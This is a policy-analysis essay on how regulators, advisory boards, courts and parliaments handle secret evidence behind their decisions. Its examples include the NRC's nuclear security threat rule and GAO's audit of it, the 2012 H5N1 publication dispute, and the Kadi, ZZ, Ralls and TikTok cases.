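Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and New York challenged the 2007 rule in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, with California's support. According to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), they argued that the refusal to include air attack was arbitrary, capricious and contrary to law, and that the NRC had broken environmental law by leaving the risk of such an attack out of its environmental assessment.

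The court denied the petition on 24 July 2009, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Judge Hall wrote the opinion, and Judge Thomas dissented in part. The court accepted the NRC's position that private guards cannot be expected to deal with every threat, as Courthouse News reported. It held that the law requires "adequate protection", not "absolute protection", so plants need not be ready for every possible attack. Congress had told the NRC only to "consider" air attack, and the NRC had argued in the final rule that this did not require it to include one in the rule.

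The judges could review this refusal under the test from the seat-belt case because the public text of section 73.1 did not mention aircraft and the NRC had published its reasons. Those reasons mostly concerned what guards may lawfully do and who defends American airspace, which a court can assess without knowing how many attackers a plant must repel. The NRC had also discussed aircraft at length, unlike the seat-belt agency, which lost because it said nothing about airbags.

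A challenge to the number of attackers would have been much harder. The court would have needed the restricted documents and the intelligence behind them, and the challengers could not have said what was wrong with a figure they had never seen. The ruling is therefore good evidence that judges can review the general part of a half-secret rule, but little evidence of whether they could review the particulars. The distinction between adequate and absolute protection explains why the NRC may set a limit, but not why it chose a particular number.

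### What the cleared auditors found

GAO had already examined the particulars. A House subcommittee chairman asked it to review how the NRC set the 2003 threat, and its auditors worked from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared the staff's successive drafts with the industry's written objections and the commissioners' votes, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had taken part. The NRC blacked out other agencies' classified material in some of the documents. When GAO asked for selected passages, all but one agency agreed to release them. GAO then wrote a classified report and a public one, and said the two were substantially the same apart from some details.

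GAO found the process "generally logical and well defined". Since 1999 the NRC staff had been developing screening criteria, such as how often terrorists had used a capability and whether they had used it in a stable country or a civil war. The commissioners accepted the number of attackers the staff recommended. But the staff had dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected that these would be too expensive to defend against or were typical of an enemy state. NRC officials said that further analysis of the intelligence, not the objections, had led to the changes. GAO noted that the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had based changes on what the industry thought feasible rather than on the terrorist threat.

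The staff had been analysing intelligence while collecting the industry's views. The NRC said it had done this to save time after 2001 and had since gone back to finishing the analysis first. GAO recommended a firmer separation, with a different office handling comments from the industry and others so that the analysts would not deal with them.

GAO's other main criticism concerned the commissioners' decision to remove further weapons that the staff wanted to include. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason, and the commissioners gave different reasons in their individual votes. One thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and another wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably cope with them. A commissioner who voted to keep the weapons told GAO that he supported including one of them because plants could afford the defence. GAO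 accepted that the commissioners were entitled to decide what was reasonable to ask of private guards, but recommended that they write down the factors they used and how they weighed them.

The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners and that their votes already explained their decisions. It gave public commenters much the same answer in the 2007 rule. It partly acted on the other recommendation. GAO later recorded that another branch would be the first to evaluate outside comments, and that the threat analysts would not be responsible for collecting any until they had given senior managers an initial assessment.

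The NRC's objection to criteria has some force, since a rigid formula might fit a new kind of weapon badly. But GAO had asked only for a list of general factors, which need not reveal anything about the weapons. Schauer's point that a reason commits the person who gives it hardly applies without such a list. If one commissioner relies on cost and another on the idea of an enemy state, nobody can predict how the NRC will treat the next weapon or say that it has been inconsistent.

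In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, told Congress that GAO's audit detailed "inappropriate influence of the nuclear industry". GAO had found only an opportunity for influence and the appearance of it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because they cannot check whether the intelligence justified dropping each weapon. Still, without the audit the public would not have known that the staff's recommendations had changed after the industry objected.

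GAO also compared two secret documents and reported that the NRC's threat for power plants was generally less rigorous than the one the Department of Energy used for its own sites at risk of radiological sabotage. The public could learn something about how much protection the NRC required without seeing either document in detail.

### What the public can judge

The table applies the five questions to the rule.

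| Question | What the public can read | What only cleared people can see |
|---|---|---|
| What is the rule? | The kinds of attack in section 73.1 | The number of attackers, exact weapons and bomb sizes |
| What is the evidence? | The method, and a summary of the aircraft studies | The intelligence, the threat assessments and the full studies |
| Why this line? | What private guards can "reasonably be expected" to defend against | The full reasons for including or excluding each weapon |
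| Who disagreed? | The votes and comments on the 2007 rule | The full 2003 votes on the particulars |
| Who outside has seen the rest? | The NRC's and GAO's accounts of who had access | GAO's classified report |

The first answer gives the public more than it may seem to. The US threshold for frontier AI models keeps even its general terms secret, so outsiders could not point out a missing category as Public Citizen did with aircraft.

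The NRC also published disagreement among its commissioners, though it was easy to miss. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the commissioners approved the rule 5–0 at a brief meeting "without discussion". They had voted in writing weeks earlier and only affirmed those votes at the meeting. The transcript, NRC (2007), shows the secretary announcing that Commissioner Gregory Jaczko had voted "to approve in part and disapprove in part". For the 2003 particulars, the public has only GAO's description of the split, without names.

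The third question has the weakest answer. The phrase "reasonably be expected" could justify a much stronger or weaker threat, and the NRC has declined to define it further. Cost makes the phrase even harder to interpret. The NRC says that cost played no part in setting the general threat, but that it may consider the cost of different ways of complying when it writes the restricted guidance. Because that guidance contains the numbers, the public cannot tell how far cost affects what plants have to withstand.

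The public text has changed little. On 16 July 2026, section 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still listed the same kinds of attack and still did not mention attack from the air. It now also applies to reactors licensed under part 53, a newer set of licensing rules. But the NRC designed the public wording so that the secret particulars could change without it. A reader of section 73.1 cannot tell whether the NRC has raised or lowered the assumed number of attackers since 2007, and GAO's published comparison of the restricted versions is 20 years old.

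## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: a judgement about hazardous evidence

In the autumn of 2011, the US government asked an expert committee whether two scientific papers were too dangerous to publish in full. The nuclear regulator could restrict its own documents by law, but these papers came from university researchers who had already submitted them to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Both papers described laboratory-made versions of H5N1, a bird flu virus, that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, had funded both.

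H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Before these studies, nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. The findings could help health officials prepare for a pandemic, but they might also help someone cause one. The committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), only advises the Department of Health and Human Services and other departments, so its recommendation would not bind the journals. But like a body that sets a safety threshold, it had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

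### Conclusions without methods

In its first recommendation, which the government announced on 20 December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors. It also said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

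The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints this announcement and the article in which 22 board members explained their reasons six weeks later. They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They feared that a person, organisation or government would use the details to develop similar viruses. They still wanted the basic result published, to warn the world that such a virus might arise naturally.

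The article shows how much a body can say about hazardous evidence without revealing the dangerous details. Readers learned what the studies had found, what kind of detail was missing, what harm the board feared and how it had weighed that harm against the benefits. In Pozen's terms this was a shallow secret. People could argue about the board's priorities but could not check how much the missing details would help an attacker. The board gave no estimate of how many people could use them, and its members admitted that such risks are hard to assess because they depend on the intentions and abilities of people who wish to do harm.

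On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They stopped trying to make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses spread more easily among mammals, and they stopped work on the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NIH and other US agencies joined the pause, and the journals held back the papers.

### Why vetted scientists did not get the full papers

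The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both papers in full and in redacted form. They reached a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, and they preferred full disclosure from a public health perspective. Before the journals published, however, they wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of laboratory safety and security. They also wanted the research pause to continue until the authorities had settled the conditions for further work.

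Their main objection to redaction was practical. Someone would have had to decide who qualified for the full text, send it securely to laboratories around the world and keep it confidential. National and international law made such a system difficult to create quickly, and the group thought health officials needed the findings urgently. The nuclear regulator had a much easier task, because it shares its restricted documents with a small group of plant owners it already licenses. No single authority had similar control over the world's flu researchers.

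Some participants also argued that redaction would achieve little, because the researchers had used well-known methods and knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. This objection is more fundamental than the lack of a distribution system, which more time might have fixed. But redaction might still have hindered someone less skilled, so its value depended on how much expertise an attacker would need.

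Diplomacy was another obstacle. Under a WHO framework that took effect in May 2011, countries where dangerous flu viruses appear are expected to share them, and recipients are expected to share the benefits. If American officials had withheld the results of research on such viruses, countries at risk might have felt cheated and become less willing to send samples.

The WHO meeting is good evidence that nobody could have built a system for selective sharing within weeks. It is weaker evidence that full publication was safe, because the organisers had asked participants to find practical solutions and leave the broader arguments for later. Some participants also had a direct interest in publishing the papers.

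### The reversal

The health department reconvened the board in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the virus's spread. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side but not how each member voted.

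| Question | The majority's view | The minority's view |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No. The viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes. They appeared to be both. |
| Would the details help health officials watch for a pandemic? | Possibly. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. | Probably not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and surveillance was too weak to catch them in time. |
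| How much did international cooperation matter? | It was essential, and withholding the details could damage it. | It was essential, but the benefits of sharing were unlikely to be fully realised in the near term. |

An outsider could see from these reasons that one factual claim had changed. In January the board members had written that one of the new viruses was still highly pathogenic. In March the majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. Outsiders could not check which description was right until they saw the papers. Even reading them did not settle the question, because the six dissenters had read the same revised paper and disagreed with the majority.

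The board's stated test had also changed. In January it had asked whether the harm of publication exceeded the benefits. In March it said it supported unrestricted publication unless misuse posed "a significant and near-term risk", or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The March test appears to favour publication more strongly. The board said it had used its existing guidelines but did not explain the difference, so readers cannot tell how much of its change of mind was due to new facts and how much to the new test.

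The options open to the board's members may have influenced their vote as much as the evidence did. According to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had "essentially" ruled out giving the details only to vetted experts, so members had to choose between full publication and none. A member who still preferred redaction might therefore have voted to publish. The board's report calls for a system to control access to future findings, but does not say whether the lack of one affected the vote.

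Outsiders also had to take the unpublished field data and the security briefing on trust, since the report includes no gist of either. The statement announcing the vote, released two weeks before the report, contained even less detail. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted that it mentioned new evidence about surveillance but "did not elaborate".

NIH director Francis Collins and the health secretary accepted the recommendation in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) repeated the majority's two main reasons, that the findings would help surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. He reported the 12–6 vote but did not answer the minority's arguments. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

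The majority did commit itself to a limit, saying that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals. This is the kind of commitment Schauer described, because people could hold the board to it when the next paper arrived.

### Osterholm's letter and the NIH's reply

The day before the fuller report appeared, the press published a leaked letter from Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters. He had sent it to Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, and copied in the rest of the board. Osterholm directs the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP's own news service, quotes his charge that officials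 had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, and thought officials had been more concerned with getting the government out of a dilemma than with weighing the risks.

He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken about whether the details would help. He called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard, because it left out careless or rogue scientists and the possibility that eco-terrorists would attack pig farming. He also revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further finding that was not in the paper, and asked how the board would treat it. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's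 paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

Patterson replied on 25 April, as CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports. She said that the agenda aimed only at a rigorous scientific discussion, that staff had sent members a draft eight days before the meeting, and that she could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented those who monitor and control the virus. She was not allowed to discuss the details of the security briefing, but said that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

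Patterson's point about the draft agenda weakens Osterholm's complaint but doesn't show that the agenda was balanced. Osterholm also said he had recommended independent experts whom the NIH did not invite, but Patterson said she had received no such suggestions. Outsiders had more evidence for judging the claims about surveillance. Maher mentions an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that surveillance programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data. That supports the minority's view of the near-term benefits, but not its view of the danger of publishing.

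The board's report had already set out the minority's scientific arguments. Osterholm's letter added an account of how officials had selected the evidence, which a record of votes and conclusions would not normally include. The public got this account only because someone leaked the letter. Patterson's reply became public after a Senate committee discussed the dispute and obtained a copy. The WHO's participants gave a second opinion on the papers, but nobody outside the meeting publicly assessed the classified briefing.

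### What later US policy requires

The board thought that officials should look for such dangers early in a project, well before a paper is ready to publish. A federal policy issued on the first day of the board's March meeting took this approach for dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. The government added further policies in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024 it issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to revise or replace it, according to *High Consequence Research Oversight* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

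The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that could have serious consequences for society, for example by making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. Studies like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would probably be ineligible for US federal money. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines the forbidden research too broadly and will hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

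Scientists have to give most of the reasons under this policy, and they give them to officials. An applicant for federal funding must state in writing whether the research falls, or might fall, within the definition. If it might, she and a review panel at her institution must analyse the risks and benefits. Before an agency can fund the work, they must also write a full assessment and a plan to ensure that it doesn't become dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body then reviews these documents and advises the agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

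The public will see much less. The review body must report on its recommendations each year without releasing information that might compromise national security, research security or business secrets. The policy does not require it to publish its reasons, votes or dissents, though it could choose to do so when it writes its own procedures. It must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This only partly meets Osterholm's complaint, because he was objecting to the experts who addressed the board.

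The policy's only provision for journals is that editors "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research. It also does not create the system for sharing sensitive findings with vetted scientists that both sides of the board called for in 2012. If privately funded or foreign researchers submit a similar paper, editors may face the same choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

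## Secret evidence shown to a court or a parliament

In the bird flu dispute, the board members who doubted the classified briefing could only complain about it, but a court can annul a decision if the government will not show it the evidence. A parliament can also ask to read confidential papers, though its members may be less independent of the government than judges are.

In the European Union (EU), the duty to give reasons comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires legal acts to state the reasons for them. The duty applies to both a central bank's bond-buying programme and a decision to freeze one person's money, but judges expect much more specific reasons for a decision about one person.

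### The five allegations against Yassin Kadi

In October 2001, at the United States' request, the United Nations (UN) put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. The EU then froze his assets. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, annulled his EU listing, partly because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then sent him a summary of the UN Sanctions Committee's reasons, received his comments and kept him on the EU list.

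The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled this second listing in 2010. It found the Commission's procedure superficial because Kadi had seen only the summary of the information against him, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed, with the support of 13 other member states. They argued that governments had given the UN its evidence in confidence, and that judges should intervene only against manifest errors. Kadi replied that the summary was never meant to serve as evidence, and that the Commission had not tried to get more information.

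In *Kadi*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) confirmed that judges can review an EU measure even if it carries out a decision of the UN Security Council. Unlike the General Court, it held that the Commission had not broken the law by failing to disclose the underlying evidence, because the Commission had never possessed it. Kadi still won, because the EU authority had to prove its reasons and he did not have to disprove them. Under the judgment, a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and judges may ask the authority for evidence, "confidential or not". If the authority cannot produce any, they must decide on the material they have and disregard any reason it does not support. The judges rejected all five reasons for listing Kadi, although one good reason would have been enough to keep him on the list.

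| Allegation | Specific enough? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kadi helped to found and run the Muwafaq Foundation, part of a network that al-Qaeda absorbed in 2001 | Yes | No evidence tied the foundation to terrorism |
| In 1992 he hired a man with links to Osama bin Laden to run its European offices | Yes | It might have justified a listing in 2002, but was too old to justify one in 2008 |
| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | No evidence let the court check the statement or judge how much weight it deserved |
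| He was a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people may have planned an attack in Saudi Arabia | Yes | No evidence supported the claim about the planning |
| He owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists | No | It named no firms, dates or extremists |

Kadi could answer the more specific allegations in detail. He produced documents to show that the foundation had stopped working by 1998, three years before it supposedly joined al-Qaeda. He said he had hired the man in 1992 for his humanitarian experience and had no reason to suspect him then. He cited auditors' reports that mentioned no terrorist funding at the bank. The Commission's replies added little. It argued, for example, that an organisation could have joined al-Qaeda after ceasing its activities. But Kadi could hardly have rebutted the claim about Albanian firms without knowing which firms it meant.

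The judgment also sets out what should happen when an authority does have secret evidence. The authority must always give the person at least the summary of reasons, and it cannot withhold the evidence from the judges because it is secret. The judges decide whether there is a good reason to keep it from the person. If they find no good reason, the authority must disclose the evidence or do without it. If they find one, they may let the person see a summary of the evidence, and they must consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the person could not answer it.

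Kadi's case did not test these rules, because the EU had no secret evidence to show anyone. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) attributes the result to the lack of proof for each reason, which it calls perhaps the most far-reaching part of the ruling. FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) points out that the UN had already lifted its own restrictions on Kadi in 2012. The judges were therefore not releasing the money of a man the UN still considered dangerous. In another case they might have to, because the requirement of proof would end the sanctions if an ally had good intelligence but refused to share it.

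### What a gist must contain

*ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided six weeks before the Kadi ruling, concerned a government that did have secret evidence. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived lawfully in Britain from 1990 to 2005 and had a British wife and eight children. In September 2006 the Home Secretary refused to let him back into the country on grounds of public security.

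ZZ appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British court that can hear evidence without showing it to the appellant. In such cases the Attorney General appoints special advocates, lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the appellant in closed hearings. They can talk to the appellant before they read the material. Afterwards they cannot communicate with him about the case without SIAC's permission, and if he writes to them they may only acknowledge the letter. A special advocate may therefore learn that the government alleges the appellant was at a meeting in Brussels, but be unable to ask him where he was that day.

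SIAC dismissed the appeal in 2008 and wrote two judgments, one open and one closed. In the open judgment, SIAC admitted that the government had disclosed "little of the case against" ZZ, and nothing on the critical issues. It considered him a serious threat "for reasons which are explained only in the closed judgment". The Court of Appeal asked the EU court whether this was lawful.

The EU court distinguished the grounds for a decision from the evidence for them. A government may withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger people or reveal how its security services work. But it must always tell the person affected the essence of the grounds, because otherwise their right to challenge the decision would be ineffective. The government must also prove that fuller disclosure would harm security, since the court held that there is "no presumption" that its claim is valid.

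Suppose an informant reports that a man bought guns for an extremist group in Brussels in March 1995. The gist given to the man might say that he obtained weapons for extremists in Belgium in early 1995. If he was elsewhere in those months, he can show it without learning who informed on him. If the gist said only that he was a threat to public security, he would have no specific claim to rebut.

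In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that ZZ had to be told at least the essence of the grounds for excluding him, even if national security weighed against disclosure, and it sent the case back to SIAC. SIAC allowed his appeal in April 2015, and he re-entered Britain that August. SIAC's reasons suggest that he did not win because of the gist he was given. Lord Justice Gross (2017), in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, quotes SIAC's finding that ZZ had been active in an Algerian extremist group into 1996 and had lied about his trips to Europe. SIAC let him return because it thought he had probably not been involved in extremism since, so it no longer considered it imperative to keep him out. ZZ still maintained that he had never learned the essence of the case against him, and his special advocate was ready to argue the same in a closed hearing. The Court of Appeal never decided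 the point, because ZZ was already back in the country.

In the 2014 appeal, Lord Justice Christopher Clarke asked what should happen if the government cannot disclose even the essence without revealing the secret. For example, if only two people knew about a meeting, any mention of it would expose the informant. The EU court told national judges to draw "the appropriate conclusions" if a government fails to disclose the essence, but did not say what those were. Gross thought Clarke's remarks had "great force" but did not decide the question.

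British courts have not extended the right to a gist to every kind of case. In *Kiani v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), an employee argued that EU law entitled him to a minimum gist in an employment claim. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this argument in 2014, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal.

### American courts and the public record

American law guaranteed less in *Ralls*. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near restricted airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, decided that the deal threatened national security. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. At the time, the government did not have to share even unclassified information about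 the basis for such decisions, and usually did not, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the President had taken Ralls's property without due process of law. The company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence he had relied on and to respond to it, according to Justia's summary of *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). Midpage's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) lists earlier cases in which the court gave a similar right to organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government handed over 3,487 pages of unclassified documents in November 2014.

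The government had withheld a striking number of unclassified pages. But *Ralls* does not create a right to a gist of the classified material. If the decisive evidence against a company is all classified, the company may receive thousands of pages and still not know what it has to answer. The ruling also concerned only procedure, because the statute bars courts from reviewing the President's finding that a deal threatens security.

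In the US Supreme Court case *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the government filed classified evidence to defend a law that would effectively ban the video app TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its US operation was separated from Chinese control. Congress does not normally have to explain its laws, but the Court assumed that this one restricted speech, so the government had to justify it under the First Amendment. SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* records that all nine justices upheld the law a week after hearing arguments.

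The majority said its decision was "based on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence". It relied on the risk that China could obtain personal data about TikTok's American users, given how much data the app collected and the Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court gave the government's contrary judgement considerable respect and asked only whether it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

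Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025) quotes him as "pleased" that the Court had not considered the classified material, because secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He noted that people must normally see the evidence against them so that they can show it is untrue. SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about 'secret evidence' in TikTok case* reports his complaint at the hearing that the government offered no way for TikTok's lawyers to read the material, although American allies often clear opposing lawyers to do so. According to Bloomberg Law's *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence*, he wanted Congress or the committee that drafts rules for the federal courts to address the problem.

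Ignoring the classified evidence was fair to TikTok in one respect, because the company could answer everything the Court relied on. But secret files can also contain material that weakens the government's case, as the FCC's blacked-out pages on power-line broadband did. A court that decides on the public record alone may never find out whether such material exists. SIAC's rules, by contrast, require the Home Secretary to file any evidence he knows of that helps the appellant.

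### The German court and the European Central Bank

When Germany's constitutional court reviewed the European Central Bank's (ECB's) bond purchases, it objected more to missing reasoning than to missing evidence. The ECB began buying large amounts of government bonds in March 2015 to raise inflation to its target of just under 2%. German citizens complained to the court that the ECB was exceeding its powers. The EU's treaties give the ECB control of monetary policy but leave economic policy mainly to the member states, and purchases on this scale affect both.

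The German court asked for the view of the EU court, which found the programme lawful in *Weiss* (2018). The EU court said that the ECB needed broad discretion, and it checked only for manifest errors. It held that the duty to give reasons does not require an institution to justify each technical choice in a general measure with a clear aim, and it accepted press releases and other ECB publications as part of the explanation.

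On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. It held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation target against the side effects of its purchases, which included cheaper borrowing for governments, losses for savers, higher house prices and the survival of companies that would otherwise have failed. It said that the EU court had made the test of proportionality meaningless by accepting the ECB's decision without evidence of this comparison. The German court did not itself say that the side effects outweighed the benefits. Unless the ECB explained itself within three months, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases.

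The two courts disagreed partly about which of them has final authority over EU acts. The EU court holds that it alone can declare an EU act invalid, because otherwise the same act could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The German court claims the right to disregard EU acts that plainly go beyond the powers Germany has transferred. The German court had a good point about the quality of the reasons, because a body that announces its aim but says nothing about the costs has left out half of a proportionality argument, much as the seat-belt agency failed to discuss airbags. But the ECB's publications had discussed some side effects, and the German court asked for much more detail than the EU court requires for general measures.

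The ECB did not want to compromise its independence by answering to a national court, so it responded indirectly. Its Governing Council discussed the side effects of the ECB's purchases on 3 and 4 June and published an account of the meeting later that month. The ECB also allowed the Bundesbank to give internal documents, some of them confidential, to the German government, which passed them to the Bundestag, the German parliament. On 2 July a large cross-party majority in the Bundestag declared that the ECB had met the court's demands.

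Some of the complainants disagreed and asked the constitutional court to enforce its judgment. The court rejected their applications on 29 April 2021 as inadmissible and in any case unfounded. It reasoned that the government and parliament have wide discretion in how they make an EU body respect the limits of its powers. Both had examined the ECB's explanation and found it adequate, so the court concluded that they had not plainly failed in their duty. It did not decide whether the ECB had weighed the costs and benefits correctly.

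The 2020 judgment produced a public account that the ECB might otherwise not have written. It is less clear what the confidential documents added. Members of parliament could not quote them, so voters learned that the documents had satisfied their representatives, but not why.

### What each reviewer could test

| Reviewer | What it relied on | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| EU court, *Kadi* | The UN summary and Kadi's replies | Whether each allegation was specific and had evidence behind it |
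| SIAC, *ZZ* | Open and closed evidence, with special advocates | Whether the facts were true and justified keeping him out |
| D.C. Circuit, *Ralls* | The procedure the government had followed | Whether Ralls could see and answer unclassified evidence |
| US Supreme Court, *TikTok* | The public record | Whether the stated risk justified the law |
| Bundestag | Public and confidential ECB documents | Whether the ECB had weighed the side effects |
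| German constitutional court, 2021 | How the government and parliament had responded | Whether they had plainly failed in their duty |

SIAC had the strongest position, because it saw the secret evidence and heard a lawyer argue against it. The Bundestag also saw confidential material, but nobody had the job of arguing that the ECB was wrong, and the Bundestag voted a week after the ECB published its account. The GAO's cleared auditors in the nuclear case had no opposing advocate either, but they spent more than a year comparing drafts and interviewing commissioners.

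### Rules have no single person to answer a gist

A gist works because the accused person knows things that the judges don't. Kadi knew when his foundation had closed, and ZZ knew why he had travelled to Belgium. If the government has made a mistake, even a short summary may be enough for the accused person to correct it.

A general threshold is different because it usually rests on forecasts and a choice about acceptable risk, not on what one person did. Suppose a rule requires extra security at laboratories that hold more than a certain amount of a toxin. The gist might say that officials have secret evidence that a smaller amount could not cause mass casualties. A laboratory cannot rebut that with an alibi, as an accused person might. The operators can say what the rule would cost them, and some may know enough chemistry to dispute the claim, but they have little reason to because they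 would like the limit to be higher. People living nearby would probably prefer a lower limit, but few of them could identify flaws in the evidence.

EU law reflects this difference. The *Kadi* judgment requires a solid factual basis because a listing "affects that person individually", and the same court asked much less of the ECB's general programme. People may also struggle to get a court to hear a challenge to a general measure. The German complainants got a hearing because the constitutional court lets voters argue that an EU body has taken powers that belong to their elected parliament.

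A useful gist for a rule would therefore have to be written for informed critics rather than for one accused person. In it, the body would need to explain what kind of harm it fears, what kind of evidence it has, how certain it is, and why it did not draw the line higher or lower. Critics could then at least look for errors in the logic. When the rule itself is public, as with the EU's compute threshold for AI models, they can also compare the number with their own data.

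Special advocates might also work better for rules than for individuals. Their greatest handicap in *ZZ* was that they could not ask their client about the secret allegations. A general rule does not depend on one person's movements, so an advocate would lose less by being unable to discuss the evidence with a client. She would need technical knowledge instead, and someone would have to decide whether she should argue for a stricter or a looser rule. Appointing two advocates, one for each side, could avoid that choice.

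### Do judges and members of parliament defer too readily?

Critics of closed hearings can argue that showing secrets to judges achieves little. Judges seldom know much about intelligence, may hear only the government's interpretation of it, and will not want to overrule a warning that could later come true. From the outside, SIAC's 2008 judgment against ZZ seems to fit this description. The Supreme Court's respect for the government's prediction about China also fits, although the Court relied on public evidence.

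Other British rulings have gone against the government. In *Regina (Secretary of State for the Home Department) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2015), the High Court held that the Home Secretary had to give SIAC and the special advocates underlying material as well as the finished assessment. In a case reported by Doughty Street Chambers, the chambers of one of the special advocates, SIAC had decided that a man would inevitably have been refused citizenship even if the Home Office had treated him fairly. The Court of Appeal considered the evidence in a closed session and found that SIAC could not reasonably have reached that conclusion. In 2015, SIAC ruled against the Home Secretary after hearing the closed case on ZZ, even though it believed most of the allegations about his past.

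These cases show that judges do not always give in to the government, but they cannot show how often judges do. Counting the government's wins in closed cases would help only a little, because its lawyers may choose closed hearings when their evidence is strong. Outsiders also cannot read closed judgments to see how well the judges questioned what they were told.

The cases suggest that judges are more willing to test claims about the past than predictions. They asked whether there was evidence that Kadi's foundation had supported terrorism, and whether ZZ had been active since 1996. In *TikTok*, which concerned what China might do, the government needed only a reasonable inference. A safety threshold depends mostly on predictions, so judges would probably defer more to secret evidence for one than they did in *Kadi*.

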